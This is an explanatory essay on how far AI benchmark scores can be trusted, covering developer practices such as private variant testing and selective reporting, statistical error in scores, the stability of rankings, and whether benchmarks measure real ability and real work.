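Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under a May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena marked the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The site also promised a public list of retired models. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, extends the label to every model tested anonymously before release but does not specify how many new votes are needed to remove it.

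Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a developer can test privately, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither, so developers can still test many variants and receive the results privately. Basing the final score mainly on new votes would remove most of the statistical bias, but the public still cannot see how many variants a company tried or how the others scored.

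### The Llama 4 model that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, in an announcement reproduced by Willison. The version of Maverick that people could download was different. It ranked 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that the differences between neighbouring models were often small.

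Luck in choosing among 27 variants is unlikely to explain most of that drop. Arena's operators wrote that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. They also said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see how the model had answered.

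Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. But anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the advertised rating would have got a different model from the one that was rated.

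In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Reporting such results together can make one model seem to combine strengths that no single version has. Arena now requires developers that publish a score through its early-release programme to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

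### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A company can also gain an advantage by helping to create the test. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. OpenAI said in the presentation that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while other models had solved less than 2%.

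Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI was free to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and admitted that it should have communicated more clearly.

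This arrangement made people suspect that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to do this. Even without training on the problems, a company that can study them might learn which kinds of mathematics its model needs more training in, an opportunity OpenAI's rivals did not have.

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, and Epoch AI ran its own test. The model scored about 10%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, which is about four times its standard error. Several other explanations are possible:

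- **More computing power.** OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the December score used "aggressive test-time compute settings". According to a TechCrunch article reprinted by Business Ghana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.
- **A different model.** OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had since made o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes a similar drop on the reasoning tests of the ARC Prize Foundation, where the released model did much worse than the December version.
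- **A better scaffold.** Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful one.
- **Different problems.** OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set contained the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Even if the model had failed every added problem, it would still have scored 15.5% on the larger set. More computing power and a different model are the best-supported explanations, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

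Epoch AI's result is also some evidence against the suspicion that o3 had memorized the answers. If it had, it should have scored well in Epoch AI's test too, unless OpenAI had trained only the December version on the answers. Errors in FrontierMath's problems probably lowered both scores.

The December comparison was misleading mainly because it put o3's result under OpenAI's most favourable conditions beside other models' results from Epoch AI's earlier tests, which used a different set-up. OpenAI had shown that its technology could solve many more of these problems, but customers could not buy that performance when o3 came out.

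### Changing numbers at a launch

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives an unusually clear view of these choices, because the Internet Archive saved several versions of the announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared them. Astra's own score on FrontierMath's hardest problems stayed at 97.6%, but the scores for two other models changed:

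| Model | First version | Later on launch day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems on a private set of 41. Astra had solved 40. Fable 5.1's total went from 36 to 32 and then to 34, so Astra's lead doubled from four problems to eight within hours, then shrank to six, although Astra's result did not change.

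Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) also changed, from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Some of the changes favoured other models. Two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a healthcare test. OpenAI also raised its older Sol model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was considering reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

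OpenAI noted in the announcement that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". This is another way of taking the best of several tries. If five effort settings were equally good, and each score had a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Readers could correct for this only if OpenAI also published the scores at the other settings.

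The choice of scaffold affected Astra's score far more than such noise did. OpenAI reported 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold but 63% with the standard one. The lower score leaves out much of what Astra can do with better tools, and the higher one is a poor guide to its performance without them. With the standard scaffold, Astra still scored well above every other publicly available model.

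## Statistical error and the stability of rankings

Even a company that publishes all its results cannot measure a model's accuracy exactly, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. A model that scores 80% on one set of questions might score 77% or 83% on another set of the same difficulty. Statistical methods can estimate the likely size of this error, and therefore the smallest lead of one model over another that is worth taking seriously.

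### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, and the grader records 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average record is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

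standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 points. A measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.4% to 85.6%.

If two models answer separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores add up. The standard error of the difference is then √2 times that of one score, assuming the two scores have similar errors. For models that score about 80%, this gives:

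| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 7.3 | ±14.3 | 20.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 4.2 | ±8.3 | 11.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 2.8 | ±5.6 | 7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 | ±0.7 | 0.9 |

Two equally good models would differ by more than the lead in the last column only 5% of the time.

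The formula works poorly for small tests with scores near 0% or 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 on *TheoPhysEval*, it gives an interval of 94% to 102%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for such cases, runs from 90% to 99.6%.

### How many questions a small lead requires

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If one model's true lead is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured lead will fall short of that threshold about half the time. To detect the lead 80% of the time, a test needs a standard error small enough that the true lead is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For accuracies p and q that differ by δ, the number of questions each model must answer is:

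n = 2.8² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ²

By this calculation, separating 80% from 82% requires 7.84 × 0.3076/0.0004, or about 6,000 questions per model. Halving the lead roughly quadruples that number. Many popular benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 questions, so they cannot reliably confirm a two-point lead in this way.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Testers can compare two models much more precisely if both answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then add little noise.

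Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 148 | 14 |
| A wrong | 4 | 34 |

Model A scores 81% and model B scores 76% on the same 200 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the 5-point lead has a standard error of 4.1 points, so it could easily be chance. A paired comparison instead uses the difference between the two models on each question. This is +1 on the 14 questions that only A answers correctly, −1 on the 4 that only B answers correctly, and 0 on the rest. The average squared difference is 18/200 = 0.09, and subtracting the square of the average difference (0.05²) gives a variance of 0.0875. The standard error is therefore √(0.0875/200), or 2.1 points. The lead is 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

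The improvement depends on how alike the models are. If A alone had solved 34 questions and B alone 24, their scores would be unchanged, but the paired standard error would be 3.8 points and the lead would not be significant. Readers therefore need the results for each question, which developers rarely publish for closed models. When two models disagree on only 10% of questions, about 2,000 shared questions are enough to distinguish a score of 80% from one of 82%.

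### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that gets a problem wrong in French will probably get it wrong in German too, so the 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 separate problems would. If questions come in related groups of m and the scores within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r).

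Miller found that, for Anthropic's models, accounting for groups of related questions raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Meta had published confidence intervals for Llama 3 without this correction, and Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

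### Two sources of variation

A score can vary because a different set of questions would have been harder or easier, and because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the run-to-run variation. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so the choice of questions contributes a variance of 1/12 and the randomness in the model's answers contributes 1/6. Averaging K answers per question reduces the total variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its original value. Four answers per question cut it in half, and more answers can never bring it below a third.

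For two such models with a correlation of 0.5 on a 198-question test, Miller calculates that averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest lead the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation mistakenly uses a question variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, while the stated assumptions give 1/12. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so averaging helps slightly more than Miller reports.

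Setting the temperature to zero removes the random variation in a model's answers with less computation than averaging repeated answers, but it can increase the variation between questions. In Miller's example, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly would always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. The variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, equal to the original total variance, and averaging repeated answers could no longer reduce it.

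Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons at ordinary temperatures, random answers usually contributed more than the choice of questions did, because current models tend to find the same questions hard. Averaging therefore helps more than Miller's example suggests. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, the smallest significant difference is about:

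| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 2–4 points |

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For models scoring around 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a lead would therefore need to be about 5.6 points to be statistically significant. Wang's data cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not correct for grouped questions.

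Published error bars can leave out part of the variation in scores. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench team for measuring only how much a score changes between runs of the same tasks, which ignores the role of chance in which tasks were included in the benchmark. These error bars are appropriate when the tasks matter in themselves, as with a famous unsolved problem, where a single success is enough. They are too narrow for a claim about how well a model works at a command line in general.

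### Retesting claims about reasoning

These errors were especially large in a wave of papers in early 2025 that tried to improve the reasoning of small open-weight models. Many relied on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, or AMC 2023, which has 40. One extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine such models 20 times each, changing only the random seed.

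They write that scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is probably the full range of scores, because 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The standard deviations in their main table go up to about 9. That much variation still makes a single run nearly useless for detecting a gain of a few points, and they recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

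They then retested published models under uniform conditions. These are some of the results for models that other teams had built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B using reinforcement learning. Each score is an average of ten runs for AIME and three for MATH500, followed by the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
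| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but those gains disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust improvements.

This conclusion is somewhat too strict. The study compares each new model's average with the spread of the starting model's single runs, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it probably did better on those 30 problems. FastCuRL also scored higher than DeepScaleR on three of the study's six tests.

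The 2025 contest is a useful check because its problems are new. DeepScaleR kept its lead of about 8 points, while STILL-3's lead shrank to 1.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues see such declines as a sign that the models had become too closely fitted to the older contest. That may be true, but with only 30 problems a year, a lead can also shrink because the new problems happen to suit the model less well.

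Other gains clearly held up in the retests. OpenThinker, which learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. Reinforcement learning also worked well on models with little previous training in answering questions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, although some of the gain may have come from practice with the format, and Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 82.9%. All of these models are small, so the retests are evidence of weak testing in one area of research rather than evidence against reinforcement learning at the leading companies.

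*What Broke & Why* (2026), a more recent paper on reinforcement learning, reaches a similar estimate of the noise. It calculates that confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each version with different seeds, and that confirming a 2-point gain takes about 100, which hardly anyone does.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Benchmarks have guided AI research well even though scores are this uncertain and also depend on the prompt, the scaffold and the answer key. Quanta Magazine reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory required researchers to lock test sets away, but they put them on the internet and used them repeatedly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) acknowledges the usual complaints, including that models exploit quirks in the data. In an essay published by the Max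 Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, he argues that benchmarks have worked because their main scientific product is the ranking of models. Rankings often stay the same from one dataset to another even when scores change.

The best evidence on the stability of rankings comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set collected to match ImageNet's original one. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models barely changed. On another version with easier images, the 13 best models lost one point of accuracy or less, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

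Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much harder test of the idea. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories, but otherwise made it as different as they could. It shares no categories with ImageNet, and software chose the images from the web by their captions, without human labelling. They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to models of the early 2020s, with the same amount of tuning for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

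This is impressive evidence that ImageNet rankings reflected real improvements in design. However, nine landmark designs from a decade of rapid progress are easier to rank than nine close rivals. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite earlier research in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some small, old datasets, and they caution that their result does not make the scores valid measures of a model's capabilities.

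Random errors in the answer key can change models' scores without changing their ranking. If a share e of the key is wrong, and models almost never match the wrong answers, a model with true accuracy p scores (1 − e)p. With 20% of the key wrong, accuracies of 80% and 70% become scores of 64% and 56%. The order is the same, but the gap is smaller, and detecting it takes about twice as many questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, yet finds that rankings are largely consistent under different scoring rules, though the gaps between models depend more on the rule. Errors that affect some models more than others can still change the order, as the bad questions in GSM8K did for DeepSeek-R1.

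### How closely language benchmarks agree

The image models were all trained on the same dataset, whereas language models are trained on different data. One language model may therefore have seen more material relevant to a given test than another, and rankings agree less closely across tests.

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs (its notes on the method also give the number as 15), using Spearman's rank correlation. If m models take both tests and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is:

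ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, equals 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Epoch AI found a median ρ of 0.73 across pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

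Epoch AI describes this as high agreement, while Zhang and colleagues described an average Kendall's τ of about 0.5 between 24 benchmarks as modest, but the two results are very similar. For normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a τ of about 0.54, which means that two benchmarks rank two models in the same order about 77% of the time. Benchmarks on similar subjects did not always agree more closely in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the average τ among nine tests of language understanding was only 0.52.

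Epoch AI's figure may also be too high as a guide to choosing between current models. Its benchmarks include results from models released years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models, in which case two unrelated tests would produce a correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries.

### Fitting a combined index

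Because benchmarks partly agree, researchers can combine them into one measure of ability. A common method applies the Rasch model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Besides ability θ and difficulty z, the formula then has a slope s for each benchmark, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − z)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an old benchmark has z = 0, a new one has z = 2, and both have a slope of 1. A model with θ = 1 should score 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, while a model with θ = 3 should score 95% and 73%. The same rise in ability adds 22 points on the old test and 46 on the new one. The method can also place two models on one scale when they have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

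The Epoch Capabilities Index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI says it runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' reported scores for the other 14. The index excludes models with fewer than four scores. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, such as at different effort settings, the index uses the highest. This suits an index of models' best performance, but it favours models tested at many settings, a bias similar to that from choosing the best of many variants.

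The index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks Epoch AI compared, though this is partly circular because those benchmarks are among its inputs. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so at least one benchmark measures something the index largely misses. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained 69% of the variation in their models' scores. A single score is therefore a reasonable summary of general ability but a poor basis for choosing a model for a particular job.

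### Close rivals

Hardt's argument is strongest for models that are far apart. At the top of a leaderboard, where readers pay most attention, the order may be mostly noise. *MÖVE* (2026), which tests 39 models on work for the German public sector, could statistically separate only 18% of neighbouring pairs of models on summarising and 5% on answering questions. Using only the public datasets raised these figures to 26% and 24%. Some internal datasets had as few as 40 examples but counted as much as public ones with over 800, so including them made the ranking less precise. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), the report on a contest to detect AI hallucinations, concludes that the order of neighbouring entries is often not robust.

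A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. The range comes from testing every pair of models and counting how many are significantly better or worse than a given model. If three of 15 models are significantly better and eight are significantly worse, the model's range is 4th to 7th.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, applied this method to 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as independent, every model had a single rank, but that ranking applies only to those questions and prompts. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects MMLU could have covered, the ranges overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. Changing the prompts made much less difference.

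A customer with a new task faces even more uncertainty, because a model's rank varies from task to task. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini propose a range that should contain the model's rank on a new task with a chosen probability. The method assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, which may not be true for a customer with unusual needs.

### What combining tasks can do to a ranking

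A ranking that combines different tasks can also change for reasons unrelated to the models at the top. Hardt's essay compares such a leaderboard to an election in which each task is a voter. The more the tasks disagree, the more sensitive the result is to irrelevant changes. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks, and someone adds two weaker models, C and D:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
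|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

C and D are worse than both A and B on the first two tasks but beat A on the third. Adding them puts B in first place, although neither A nor B has changed. This could not happen if all three tasks ranked the models in the same order.

Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would prevent this reversal, but it gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely. A fitted index also depends on the mix of tests, so adding ten more programming benchmarks would favour models that are especially good at programming.

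Rankings also don't show how good the models are. If two companies' models both improve from 30% to 90% on a test, their order stays the same even though both have become much more useful. A combined index does record the distances between models, but its units depend on the curve and the choice of benchmarks, and adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, which is more important than its first place among the five agents, because it could have come first by solving 10.

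## What a score says about ability and real work

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key, no leaked questions and a tiny standard error, and still measure poorly the ability people use it to judge. How well a test measures what it is meant to measure is called its construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for testing qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

### What GSM8K measures

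*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the ability it is meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claim people base on the result. One example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its creators offered as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability".

| Link | In GSM8K | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Mathematical reasoning in several steps | People mean different things by "reasoning" |
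| Task | Word problems that need only basic arithmetic | A model may misread the problem, slip in the arithmetic or remember the answer |
| Metric | Exact match with the answer key | Bad reasoning can reach the right number, and a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero |
| Claim | The model reasons well | Skill at school problems may not carry over to law or medicine |

Suppose that a model solves a problem only if it reads the text correctly, plans the right steps and makes no arithmetic mistakes, and that its success at each is independent of the others. Two models both read correctly 98% of the time and plan correctly 90% of the time, but one gets the arithmetic right 99% of the time and the other 85%. They will score about 87% and 75%, although they reason equally well.

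GSM8K's creators saw this problem and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest building the remedy into the benchmark, so that it does not depend on each tester's set-up. The model would answer with an expression such as 3 × 8 − 5, and the grader would calculate the result.

The choice of questions can also limit what a score shows about ability. Contestants in the AIME mathematics competition can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

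Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they doubt its validity as a test of general logical reasoning.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

GSM8K was one example in a larger review by Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading AI conferences. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and the language model GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

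| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, meaning that the term had several possible definitions or no clear one. Some papers gave no definition, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of their subject. A benchmark for a contested term, such as "harmless", can still be useful if its authors state which meaning they chose.

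These percentages depend a fair amount on the reviewers' judgment. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. Even so, the 16% figure is hard to dismiss, because a reader can see fairly easily whether a paper contains a statistical test.

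### Can any test measure general ability?

Some researchers think better definitions would not be enough to support the broadest claims. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure general ability in language or vision. They compare such a dataset to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

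Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English tests. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licensing. They did not start from a theory of what understanding a language involves. ImageNet's creators aimed to cover the world of objects, but 45% of the pictures in a 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% from China. A Hindi image search for "wedding" would have produced a very different set of pictures.

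Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores across unrelated tasks. They cite Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for identifying irises, but judging whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. They would reserve benchmarks for specific, practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a model's errors.

A finite test could measure general language ability if its questions were sampled from all language tasks, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people can describe a country well because pollsters can sample from the whole population. But nobody has a list of all language tasks to sample from. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used any random sampling, and those samples came from much narrower sets.

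There is also a statistical reply to Raji and colleagues, which is that even an arbitrary collection of tasks could measure general ability reasonably well. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. If two tests reflected a single general ability to the same degree, and the other influences on their scores were unrelated, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that general ability accounted for 73% of the variation in each.

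Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested what such correlations mean. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or behaviour each was supposed to measure. If the labels are right, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But except for summarisation, tests with different labels often agreed as closely as tests with the same label.

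The answers to individual questions gave the same result. For each pair of tests, Desai and colleagues used the Rasch formula to predict the models' answers, first giving each model one ability for both tests and then a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this chance by only 0.011 when a reasoning test was paired with a knowledge test and by 0.016 when two reasoning tests were paired, so the reasoning tests differed slightly more from one another than from the knowledge tests.

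This correlation is evidence that the tests share a common factor, and against the idea that each measures the separate ability it is named for. It does not establish what the factor is. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, language skills and arithmetic may rise together among models because newer models have had more training of every kind. The correlation would still be useful for prediction, but it might not hold for a model trained mainly for one kind of work.

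Benchmarks may also rank models similarly partly because the tests are built in similar ways. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, scoring format predicted the agreement between two rankings about twice as strongly as subject did. A model that is good at multiple choice has an advantage on every multiple-choice test.

A single overall score also doesn't show which leading model is better at a particular kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led on the software version by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software score. Epoch AI's October 2026 newsletter listed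 Fable 5.1's overall score as 166, so a revision to the index can change a score by as much as the gap between two leading models.

### Code that passes tests but needs more work

Another way to judge a score is to ask the people who would receive the work. METR (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified by recruiting four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all of the patches had passed the tests.

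The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had previously accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the scores from the automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed those tests would have needed changes.

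Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, which is a more serious failure of the tests. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which an automatic pass-or-fail score barely measures.

The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. A model at 34% would then have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this, with one exception in 27 tasks, but OpenAI has found that tests written for one change can be too strict. Correcting for overly strict tests would narrow the gap somewhat.

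METR's study shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that a project could accept 60% of the model's fixes as they stood. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

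### Whole jobs and partial credit

Scores are lower on tests closer to paid work, but they are also rising fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the models account for only part of the rise since the index's release.

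Epoch AI tried the same idea on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard for an employee.

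A model can earn most of the marks on a job and still not get the whole job right. Similarly, a model that gets 90% of tokens right will get only about 35% of ten-token answers completely right, if its errors are independent. An employer who needs finished work cares how often the whole job is right, while one with someone to correct drafts may care more about the average mark.

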